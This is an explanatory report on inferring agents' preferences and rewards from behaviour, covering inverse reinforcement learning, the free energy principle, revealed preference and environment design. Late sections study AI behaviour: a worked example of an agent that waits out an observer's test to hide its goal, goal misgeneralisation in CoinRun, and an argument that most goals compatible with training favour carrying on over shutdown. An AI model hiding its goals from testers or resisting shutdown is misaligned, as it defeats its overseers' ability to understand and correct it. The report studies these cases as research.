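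Their argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs to the program, so an agent that seeks A competently and one that hates A but plans perversely are about equally simple. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that gives any chosen pair of reward and planner a very short description.

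The choice between these pairs matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because somebody who accepts the second row of the table would try to keep it out of A. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't settle which pair is right. If room A loses its contents and the agent stops going there, the sensible explanation is that it no longer wants A. The reversed explanation is that it used to hate A, went there because it plans perversely, and stopped once it no longer hated the room.

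Devaluation experiments avoid this only by assuming that illness makes food less attractive to a rat. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation alone can't supply. Hardly anyone would dispute the one about rats, but the disagreement over people who kept pressing for a snack was about a similar assumption, that eating your fill of something makes you stop wanting to earn more of it.

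A commenter, Veedrac, objected that people aren't arbitrary mathematical functions, and that a preference for a happy life over agony is a fact about a person. By analogy, a temperature scale could use numbers that rise or fall as things get hotter. Neither scale would be simpler, but some things would still be hotter than others. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that attributing preferences to someone is an interpretation. People tend to agree on these interpretations because they share instincts for understanding one another, which an outside observer might lack.

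Both sides can accept that behaviour alone isn't enough, since Veedrac appeals to knowledge about which mental states are good. Evidence from inside the agent may help, but it needs interpreting too. For example, mink locked out of their pool had more cortisol in their urine. To treat this as evidence that they valued the pool, we have to assume that mink don't enjoy stress.

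## Is preference just what an agent does most?

This report has so far treated preference as separate from behaviour, so an observer can be wrong about it. Some neuroscientists and physicists instead define what an agent values by where it spends its time, and some economists define preference as a summary of what an agent chooses. If either group is right, there is no hidden ranking behind the behaviour for an observer to find.

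### An agent as the states it occupies

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the *free energy principle* to explain perception, action and self-organisation with a single rule. The best case for applying it to preference starts from survival. Fish die if they spend long out of water, so a biologist who recorded where fish spend their time would also learn where they need to be. On Friston's account, the two match because keeping to a limited set of states is what makes something a fish.

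Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, make this idea precise. They imagine countless copies of an agent m, each a point in the space of possible states, and define the agent by how densely the copies fill each region. This density, written p(x|m), has to stay constant, or the agent would turn into something else. For example, an organism whose temperature leaves the usual range generally becomes "a dead agent".

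Friston and Ao also assume that the agent is *ergodic*, which here means that one copy, followed for long enough, divides its time among the regions in the same way as the whole crowd is spread over them. The density therefore equals the agent's *sojourn time*, the share of time it spends in each region. The *surprise* of a state is −ln p(x|m), which is large where the agent seldom goes. The long-run average of surprise is the *entropy* of the density, a measure of how widely the agent's time is spread. Value is surprise with the sign reversed:

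V(x) = ln p(x|m)

They call this value because the agent tends to climb it. Suppose an agent moves along a line. Random jolts of strength Γ spread the crowd of copies from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate Γ p′(x), and a steady flow f(x) carries it back at a rate f(x) p(x). The density stays constant if the two cancel, which gives

f(x) = Γ p′(x)/p(x) = Γ V′(x)

So the flow always points towards states where the agent spends more time. If a person's temperature follows a bell curve around 37°C with a standard deviation of half a degree, V is 2 units lower at 38°C than at 37°C, and the person spends about 7.4 times as long near 37°C as near 38°C. Dupont and colleagues used much the same mathematics for narwhals but assumed that time spent reflects attractiveness, whereas Friston and Ao make this true by definition.

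In inverse reinforcement learning, rewards determine values, and values determine the policy. Friston and Ao reverse the order, so that the policy determines the density and the density determines value. On their account, the agent on the five-place map that wants only A values A and the corridor K equally, at ln 0.5 (−0.69). An agent that moves at random values the hallway most, at −0.98, compared with −2.08 for each room.

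Friston and Ao acknowledge that value doesn't determine the whole policy. The flow can have a circulating part, which moves the agent around without changing the density. The guards who walk clockwise and anticlockwise differ only in this part, so both value all three rooms equally.

### Value as evidence

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, apply the same idea to what an agent senses. They complain that ordinary theories of value are circular, because they explain behaviour as maximising value and then define value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. Their alternative is

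V(s|m) = ln P(s|m)

where s is an observation and m is now the agent's model of what causes its observations. Statisticians call P(s|m) the *evidence* for the model, since an observation supports a model that made it probable. In *active inference*, as Friston and colleagues call their theory of behaviour, the agent acts to bring about the observations that its model makes probable.

Suppose that in a rabbit's model there is a 20 per cent chance that a fox is near, and leaves rustle with probability 0.9 if there is a fox and 0.1 if there isn't. The evidence from a rustle is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so its value to the rabbit is ln 0.26, or −1.35. A real animal can't add up every possible cause of a sound. In the theory, it therefore minimises *variational free energy*, which is surprise plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its beliefs about the causes from the correct ones. The rabbit's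 free energy is 1.35 if it correctly puts the chance of a fox at 69 per cent after the rustle, and 1.43 if it puts the chance at 50 per cent. Free energy is never below surprise, so reducing it limits how large the surprise can be.

This theory has no separate rewards or costs. It describes an animal that dislikes thirst as one that expects not to be thirsty and drinks to make that expectation come true. Friston and colleagues point out that several combinations of beliefs and costs can fit the same decisions, and they remove this ambiguity by putting all the costs into the beliefs. This is a convention, like the economists' choice of an anchor, and it gives a single description of the agent without showing that the alternatives are wrong.

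### Preferences that a modeller writes in

People who build active inference agents usually give them a *preference distribution*, also called prior preferences, instead of calculating preferences from the states the agents have visited. This distribution gives the probability that each state or observation should have. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) explains that a modeller generally has to specify it in advance, because most of these agents can't learn what they should do. The agent then favours plans whose predicted states closely match this distribution, and plans that teach it about its environment.

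The states an agent reaches can be very different from the ones it prefers. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a 3 × 3 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some agents had preferences that put nearly all the probability on the goal square, with no intermediate goals, and these agents reached it 14.2 per cent of the time. The shortest route takes four moves and each run had only five steps, including the start, so even a perfect agent would have spent 20 per cent of its steps on the square it preferred to occupy almost all the time.

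An agent can also settle in a place that its preference distribution doesn't favour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, put an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent used energy at every step and died if it ran out. Its preference distribution was uniform over all combinations of place and energy, except for a low probability of having no energy. When the researchers made its choices nearly deterministic, it settled beside one food source. It could eat there and also find out whether food was present, which it couldn't do from a distance.

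The entropy of this agent's visits fell from 2.7 to 0.7 as the researchers made its choices less random. That is like going from visiting 15 squares equally often to visiting only two. Its visits would suggest a strong preference for one corner, but its designers had given it no preference between the corners.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared an agent that has a preference distribution with one that has none and acts only to keep as many future paths open as possible. The second agent also went to food when its energy ran low, because a dead agent has no paths left. So regular trips to food don't show that a designer gave the agent a preference for food.

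### A prisoner and a candle flame

The distinction between achieved and preferred states matters most for agents that don't get what they want. Suppose a prisoner spends 90 per cent of the time in a cell and 10 per cent in the yard. If V is calculated from the prisoner's own sojourn times, it is −0.11 for the cell and −2.30 for the yard, which makes the cell the more valuable state. The figures are the same for somebody with a chronic illness who is in pain nine hours out of ten, so pain is the more valuable state even if they spend most of their income on treatment.

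A defender could reply that the density describes a kind of agent, not an individual. People in general spend little time in cells, so a cell is a surprising place for a person to be. This gives a sensible answer for the prisoner but abandons the assumption that one agent spends the same share of its time in each state as the whole population does. If one person in a hundred is in prison for life and spends 90 per cent of their time in a cell, while everyone else spends none, the population as a whole spends 0.9 per cent of its time in cells.

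Inferring preference from how often people are in a state also gives the wrong answer for people with unusual tastes. Solitude is rare among human beings, so it would get a low value even for a hermit who loves it. A defender of this view could treat hermits as a separate kind of agent, but would then need a reason not to do the same for prisoners. The obvious reason is that hermits want to be alone and prisoners don't want to be locked up, but that assumes the facts about preference that the frequencies were supposed to supply.

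Inanimate things raise the opposite problem. A candle flame stays within a narrow range of shapes and temperatures, so by the same formula it values them. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) accepts something close to this, stating that anything that reaches a steady state away from thermal equilibrium "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". In an invented dialogue in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, a critic worries that a theory covering both bacteria and candle flames can't be tested, and the theorist replies that universality isn't a drawback.

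Other defenders claim less. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, say that the principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and describes systems that "look as if" they hold beliefs, where "belief" means only a probability density. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots* (2026) calculates free energy for spots in a simulated chemical reaction but doesn't claim that the reaction itself does. On this reading, the principle can describe a flame without implying that it wants anything, so the same description of a prisoner doesn't show what the prisoner wants.

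### The dark room

Critics asked why agents that minimise surprise don't find a dark, quiet room, where nothing unpredictable happens, and stay there. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) reply that this confuses predictable sensations with sensations that are unsurprising under the agent's own model. If an animal's model includes food, warmth and company, starving in the dark would be very surprising under that model.

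Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among twenty ordinary sensations. Staying in the dark room is perfectly predictable, but each moment there has a surprise of 4.6. Experiencing all twenty ordinary sensations equally often is much less predictable, but each moment has a surprise of only 3.0, so the agent has a reason to leave the room.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues also explain why agents seek variety. They define the value of a plan as minus the divergence between its likely outcomes and the desired ones, and show that this equals

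entropy of the outcomes + average of ln P(outcome|m)

The first term rewards variety, and the second acts like expected utility. They think this may be why people care more about variety when buying chocolate bars than when buying cars, since chocolate bars differ little in utility.

The reply to the dark-room objection works only because the desired probabilities stay fixed. If the agent updated them to match its experience, a long enough stay in the room would make darkness the least surprising sensation. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that these probabilities don't depend on sensory input. An agent locked in the room would therefore have a sojourn time near 100 per cent for darkness and a desired probability of 1 per cent. Only the desired probability resembles a preference, although both numbers are written as p(·|m) in this literature.

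### What the mathematics requires

Friston's argument also needs a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. This boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of sensory and active states. Once an observer knows these states, the agent's internal states give no further information about the outside world. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that different papers define the blanket in ways that aren't equivalent. They also give a counterexample to the original lemma connecting a system's internal states to inference about the outside. They don't think this rules out the general idea. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, a reply to them, suggests reading their work as a critique of early formulations.

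*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) lists the assumptions that remain. The system and its environment must both be at steady state, which means the probability density over the system's states can't change over time. A growing child's density changes every year. The system also can't have several competing patterns to settle into, as someone who might spend life free or in prison does. These assumptions are reasonable for body temperature over a few weeks but hard to defend for a whole human life.

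Recent restatements differ in how much of the original idea they keep. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still describes a system whose dynamics push it back towards regions of high steady-state probability. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) expresses the idea using the principle of stationary action from physics, and describes a system that revisits states and paths characteristic of its type. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, separates active inference from the free energy principle and builds active inference agents with standard methods for minimising a divergence. These agents predict future sensations from a steady-state distribution, but that distribution is part of the agent's model of the world, so it could be wrong about where the agent actually ends up.

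### Preference as a summary of choice

Economists who equate preference with choice don't need a theory of steady states. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that a utility function is just an index of what a person chooses from the available options. Economists use it to predict choices when prices or incomes change, and it implies nothing about the brain, so a brain scan can't refute it. They leave other fields to explain how people reach their choices and whether those choices make them happy.

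This position has advantages. It applies equally to people, households and firms, even though they reach decisions in very different ways, and it requires only data on choices, which are often all economists have. Afriat's theorem gives it a precise test, since a consistent record of purchases always fits some utility function. An economist who takes this view also doesn't need to say which of the many utility functions that fit is in the buyer's head.

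Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that choice depends on belief as well as preference. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he discusses Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo could have had a life with Juliet, but his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to that life. Hausman also points out that game theory relies on preferences among final outcomes, although no player chooses an outcome alone. Each player chooses a move, and the best move depends on what they expect the others to do.

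Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a case where the options on offer change what someone believes. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept rather than go home. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, you might have gone home. That would break the weak axiom, since you would choose tea over going home in one case and the reverse in the other. Your tastes would be the same in both cases, but you would have learned something about your host from the offer of cocaine. Sen also argued, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes choose from commitment, against what they would otherwise prefer, and that a single ranking based on choice can't represent this.

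Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) replies to the objection about belief. Thoma accepts that economists must consider a person's beliefs when describing their options, but not that preference must therefore be a mental state. Tea with a respectable acquaintance and tea with somebody who keeps cocaine are different options, so your choices are consistent. Similarly, Romeo chose between death and what he took to be life without Juliet. Preferences can still be a summary of choices between options described this way.

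Thoma's reply saves the definition, but it means that Romeo's choice reveals nothing until the observer knows what he believed, and choices alone may not show this. There must also be a limit on how finely the observer can divide options. If tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday can always count as different options, no two choices ever conflict.

Even if preference is a summary of choice, it isn't a summary of time spent. On the five-place map, the agent that wants only A makes all its long-run visits to the corridor, K, from room A. Room A has no other exit, so none of those visits is a choice. The agent does choose at the start, in H, where it picks K over B. If the options are places, this choice reveals a preference for K over B, but if they are whole routes, it reveals only that the agent prefers a route to A over a route that starts in B. An economist would need to know how far ahead the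 agent looks to decide which description is right.

### Making the world look likely

A utility function can also become a probability distribution without any claim about where the agent spends its time. John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), shows how in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. He starts from the fact that an efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, using −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for the common letter E and four symbols for the rare letter Q.

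Now suppose a builder wants a house. Wentworth imagines a model M₂ in which a house is probable and a pile of timber is not. In the code that fits this model, a world with a house has a short description, so the builder shortens the world's description by building one. For any utility function u over a finite number of outcomes, he sets

P(x|M₂) ∝ exp(α u(x))

where α is any positive number. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome using M₂. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) uses a similar conversion to relate prior preferences to expected utility.

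M₂ is a target, but a successful agent needn't reproduce its probabilities. Suppose an agent can choose freely between rooms B and C, and M₂ gives B 60 per cent and C 40 per cent. Wentworth's agent always goes to B, because that gives an average description length of 0.74 bits, whereas splitting its visits 60 to 40 gives 0.97 bits. An agent of the kind Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe would split its visits 60 to 40, because it minimises only the divergence from the target. Average description length is that divergence plus the entropy of the outcomes, so minimising it also favours less varied outcomes.

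On the five-place map, the agent can't match the target even if it tries. Take the place it occupies at a random late step as the outcome, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for everywhere else:

| Place | Target with α = 1 | Target with α = 5 | Achieved share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.5% | 97.4% | 50% |
| K | 14.9% | 0.7% | 50% |
| H | 14.9% | 0.7% | 0% |
| B | 14.9% | 0.7% | 0% |
| C | 14.9% | 0.7% | 0% |

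Both targets express the same utility function, and both lead to the same behaviour. With α at 1, each step in A takes 1.3 bits and each step elsewhere takes 2.7, so the agent does best by being in A as often as the map allows. The corridor has the same target probability as B and C, but the agent spends half its time there. No value of α would make the target match the share of time the agent spends in each state, because A always has a higher target probability than the corridor.

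Some utility functions don't give a proper target distribution. If utility rises with the number of paperclips and that number has no limit, the values of exp(α u(x)) add up to infinity. Wentworth instead compares how many more bits one outcome needs than another, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. This preserves the differences in utility, but it leaves no target frequency for an observer to compare with the agent's visits.

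## Which changes to the environment separate rival explanations?

A longer record of an agent going back and forth between corridor K and room A won't show which of them it wants. Once the observer knows the agent's policy, more steps only confirm it. On a different map the agent faces different choices, and agents that behaved alike before may behave differently.

If the agent on the five-place map becomes able to stay where it is, one that wants only A will settle there, as before, while one that wants only K will remain in K. Suppose instead that someone cuts the link between K and A while the agent is in the hallway, H. The agent that wants A can no longer reach it, and if it moves at random, it will spend a sixth of its time in K. The agent that wants K will go there every second step.

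The table adds an agent from earlier, which dislikes H, likes B, C and K equally, and gets nothing from A:

| Agent | Original map | Staying allowed | K–A link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only A | Alternates between K and A | Stays in A | Wanders between H and B, C or K |
| Wants only K | Alternates between K and A or H | Stays in K | Alternates between K and H |
| Dislikes H | Alternates between K and A | Stays in B, C or K | Wanders between H and B, C or K |

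Cutting the link tells the agent that wants A apart from the one that wants K, but not from the one that dislikes the hallway. Letting the agents stay put tells the agent that wants A apart from both of the others. Locking room B wouldn't tell any of them apart. An observer therefore has to choose a change based on which rival explanations they want to test.

### When two environments are enough

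Cao and colleagues work out when records from two environments determine the reward function. They assume entropy-regularised agents with the same reward function in both environments, and an observer who knows both policies and both sets of dynamics. In a single environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same are those of the form w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′), where w assigns any number to each state. A change can escape notice in both environments only if it has this form in each:

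w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′)

for every state and action. The environments are *value-distinguishing* if this equation holds only when w₁ or w₂ is the same in every state. In plain words, the only change that leaves behaviour the same in both environments is adding one constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the two records then either fix the reward up to a constant or fit no shared reward at all.

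The earlier example with rooms X and Y can meet this condition. Suppose the door out of X starts to stick, so that half of all attempts to leave X fail, and γ stays the same. Staying put works as it did before, so the equation for staying in each room reduces to (1 − γ)w₁ = (1 − γ)w₂. That makes w₁ and w₂ equal, and the equation for leaving X becomes

w(X) − γ w(Y) = w(X) − γ [ ½ w(X) + ½ w(Y) ]

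This is true only if w(X) = w(Y), so the sticking door is enough.

The three reward functions in the earlier table for these rooms all made the agent leave X on 10 per cent of steps. With the sticking door, the agent would try to leave on 10 per cent, 80 per cent and 0.1 per cent of steps, respectively. The last figure comes from the rewards that favour Y, which give the agent a large penalty for leaving X and make up for it in Y. When the door sticks, the agent receives the penalty but nothing to offset it, so it almost stops trying to leave.

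A second environment also lets the observer discover that the model is wrong, which is impossible with only one because any policy there fits some reward function. In this example, three differences between the four actions' rewards matter, and the two policies give four probabilities, which leaves one to check the model.

All this depends on attaching the reward to the attempt to leave. If the agent received the penalty only when it got through the door, the penalty and the later benefit would still cancel, however badly the door stuck. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, so no change to the doors could reveal it.

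### Changing the agent's patience

The two environments can differ in the discount factor alone. In rooms X and Y with working doors, the penalty that cancels an extra reward in Y one step later depends on the discount factor. No single penalty works at both 0.9 and 0.95, so observing the agent at both values identifies the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. Their program used the policy at a discount factor of 0.95 to find rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true ones. When they added the policy at a discount factor of 0.25, the program consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

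Changing the discount factor on the original five-place map doesn't separate the rival explanations, because the agent still has to alternate between two groups of places, one containing H and A and the other containing B, C and K. It collects any amounts added to the two groups' rewards on alternate steps whatever it does, so they don't affect its choices at any discount factor. Comparing the original map with one that has no link between K and A doesn't help either, because the agent still has to alternate between the same groups.

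Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test a computer can run. When only the discount factor changes, the observer lists the next-state probabilities for each action and subtracts those of other actions available in the same state. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when n − 1 of these differences are independent. The five-place map therefore needs four independent differences. The choice between B, C and K gives two, and the choice between H and A gives one. Letting the agent stay in H adds the fourth.

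Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an *exogenous variable*, a part of the state that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. If an agent gets an extra reward on windy days whatever it does, its behaviour won't reveal that reward. The agent's group on the original five-place map is like the weather, because it switches at every step and the agent can't prevent that.

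An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to separate the rival explanations. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where wind pushed them, with a different wind pattern in each environment. Once they had observed agents in four environments, observing agents in more environments added no information about the reward. The reward was still not identifiable, but any reward that fitted the behaviour in all four environments predicted the right behaviour under other wind patterns.

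Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. A door that sticks once in a million attempts meets it, but the observer would need an enormous record to notice any difference in behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that when the equations barely have a unique solution, small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Choosing what to change

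An observer who can redesign the environment can test rival explanations much more directly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and then see what an optimal agent would do in each state. The agent's reward depends only on the state.

Their method first finds the agent's best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair, so its choice shows which state it likes at least as much as the other. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates about half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between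 staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter raises α in the next experiment if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent declines. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent determines the state's position on a scale from worst to best.

With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). For five places, thirteen well-chosen experiments are enough to recover preferences that can't be recovered from even an endless record on the original map. Three experiments find the best place, at most three more find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles locate the rest to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

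The experimenter still can't identify the scale's zero point or unit, or rule out that the agent likes everything equally. Amin and Singh call these limits *representational*, as opposed to *experimental* limits, which a better choice of environment can remove. Cao and colleagues can also recover the unit because they assume a known amount of randomness, which the observer can measure rewards against.

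Few experimenters can send an agent from any place to any other with whatever probability they like. Amin and Singh therefore also tested an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 randomly built mazes, the largest error was 0.97, about the value of a smaller reward. When the experimenter chose the mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error after 25 mazes was 0.27.

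Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each new environment to be the one where acting on the current reward estimate would lose the most reward, averaged over the reward functions that are still plausible. They tested this on a maze with three goal squares and patches of lava. In a fixed maze, the agent always went to the nearest goal, so its routes revealed nothing about the other two. Three designed mazes, with two routes through each, revealed all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes didn't, partly because some had no route to any goal.

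Kleine Buening and colleagues also gave several methods 50 demonstrations each in continuous tasks, then tested the inferred rewards in environments that the methods had never seen. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100, the results were:

| Task | One environment | Random selection | Designed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopping robot | 34 | 56 | 52 |
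| Running robot | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimming robot | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Using several environments helped with all three robots, but choosing them carefully clearly helped only in the maze and with the swimmer. Two methods that only imitated the expert still scored 110 and 130 with the swimmer, because the expert's movements also worked well in the altered environments. In the maze, more demonstrations in the same environment did not significantly improve results.

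*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method with performance guarantees. The observer cycles through all the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then picks whichever environment would add the most information. The worst loss from acting on the inferred reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

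Collecting several kinds of feedback in one environment doesn't replace changing the environment. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a person demonstrate good routes, compare routes, correct them or stop them early. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous.

### If the reward, the agent's knowledge or its candour changes

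These methods assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. Suppose that somebody empties room A on the day that staying put becomes possible, and the agent settles in the corridor. An observer who didn't know that A had been emptied would conclude that the agent had never wanted A and had been avoiding the hallway. Devaluation experiments change an outcome's worth on purpose, but here the change would be accidental, and the observer would mistake it for evidence about the old reward. The observer could detect some of these changes, but not all, from the leftover number in the two-room example.

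The same problem arises when the observer combines records from different agents, whose tastes may differ. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by assuming that each agent's reward is a different mixture of a few shared components. The observer can then use other agents' visits to a state to help estimate its reward for an agent that never goes there. Because the method pools agents in the same environment, it helps fill gaps in the record but does not provide the varied dynamics that are also needed.

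The agent also has to know how the new environment works. An agent that wants A but doesn't know the link has been cut will keep going to the corridor to look for a way through, much as an agent that wants K would. If it doesn't know it can stay put, it will keep alternating between K and A, and the observer may conclude that it likes them equally. An agent acting from habit would give the same impression. Giving the agent time to learn before recording starts reduces this problem. The mink in the door-pushing experiment, for example, had seven days with each weight.

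Agents that know the environment may still choose badly. Villin and colleagues show that this adds an error proportional to how far the agent falls short of the best it could do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the agent gets a different kind of bonus for randomness, one that lets it avoid poor actions altogether, a record from one environment can be consistent with even more rewards than Cao and colleagues found.

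Finally, the agent must not change its behaviour because somebody is testing it. Suppose an agent that wants only A starts in K and can stay there. It knows the observer will watch for five steps, counting the start, and then lock A permanently if the agent has gone there. With γ at 0.9, going straight to A earns 3.10 before the door locks. Waiting in K until the test ends and then moving to A for good earns 5.90, so the agent waits, and the observer wrongly concludes it wants the corridor.

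The agent is still maximising the same reward, but the observer's plan to lock the door is now part of the dynamics, and the observer's model omits it. A longer test makes waiting less worthwhile. This agent would go straight to A if the test lasted eight steps or more, whereas one with a discount factor of 0.99 would wait through a test of up to 69 steps.

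## Can the goals of trained AI systems be read from where they go?

An agent can mislead an observer on purpose by waiting for a test to end, but an AI system can also mislead the people who trained it without planning to, because it has never been in a situation that would reveal its goal. In *reinforcement learning*, designers write a reward function, and a program adjusts the agent's policy by trial and error until the agent earns a high return. The designers know the reward function exactly. But training only tests the policy in the states the agent visits, so neither the visits nor the rewards can distinguish between goals that call for the same actions in those states.

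### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Every successful training run had ended at the coin, which was also the far right of the level, so those runs were equally consistent with the goals "get the coin" and "go right".

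Counting the coins the agent collected would hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. This is weak evidence that the agent wanted the coin, because a baseline agent that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent of levels. The coin was often in its way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and getting stuck. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have attracted it a little.

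The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it got there, it went through and kept going right. However, training had also produced a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state and guides the policy's learning. The critic gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. These value estimates suggested that the goal was to reach the wall, while the agent's movements suggested that it was to go right, and the designers had rewarded neither.

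In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys had only been a means of opening chests in training, but the agent now pursued them all even though half were useless.

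More varied training helps for the same reason that a second environment helps an observer. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

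Armstrong and colleagues instead let their agent explore 50 of the new levels without rewards. Their algorithm then found the ambiguity by itself and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person had to choose between them, which they could do by comparing two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

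### Every goal that fits the training

Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as every reward function under which the trained agent's action is best in all the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They then ask what an agent with a goal from this set would do in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

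They build on the theorems about options and power, but rearrange only the rewards of unvisited states, so every rearranged goal stays in the set. Suppose the shutdown state has reward r(S) and another new state has reward r(R), with no negative rewards. The agent collects r(S) once. If it carries on, it can collect r(R) repeatedly, for V discounted visits. Shutting down is therefore optimal only if

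r(S) ≥ V × r(R)

If V is greater than 1, r(S) must be the larger reward. Swapping the two rewards then makes carrying on better. When γ is 0.9, V is 10 for a state that the agent can reach in one step and stay in. If there are five such states, at least five rearranged goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with training, and that the new situation leads only to states the agent never saw in training. The CoinRun experiments cast doubt on the second assumption. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents several times from different random starting points, and the same behaviour emerged each time. They suggest that training favours goals that are simpler to learn or provide rewards more often. If so, counting the compatible goals shows how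 many goals are compatible with training, but is a poor guide to which one an agent will have.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

An observer may also want to know whether a system has a goal at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to something if doing so helps predict its behaviour.

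To calculate it, the observer picks a candidate utility function and models agents that pursue it with different levels of competence, each otherwise as random as possible. In a Markov decision process, these are entropy-regularised agents that differ only in their consistency, β. If π_β is the policy of such an agent and every state has k possible actions, the score is

the largest value, over all β, of the expected sum of [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k) ]

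where the expectation is over the states and actions of the real agent. The score is therefore how much better the candidate goal predicts the agent's actions than guessing at random does.

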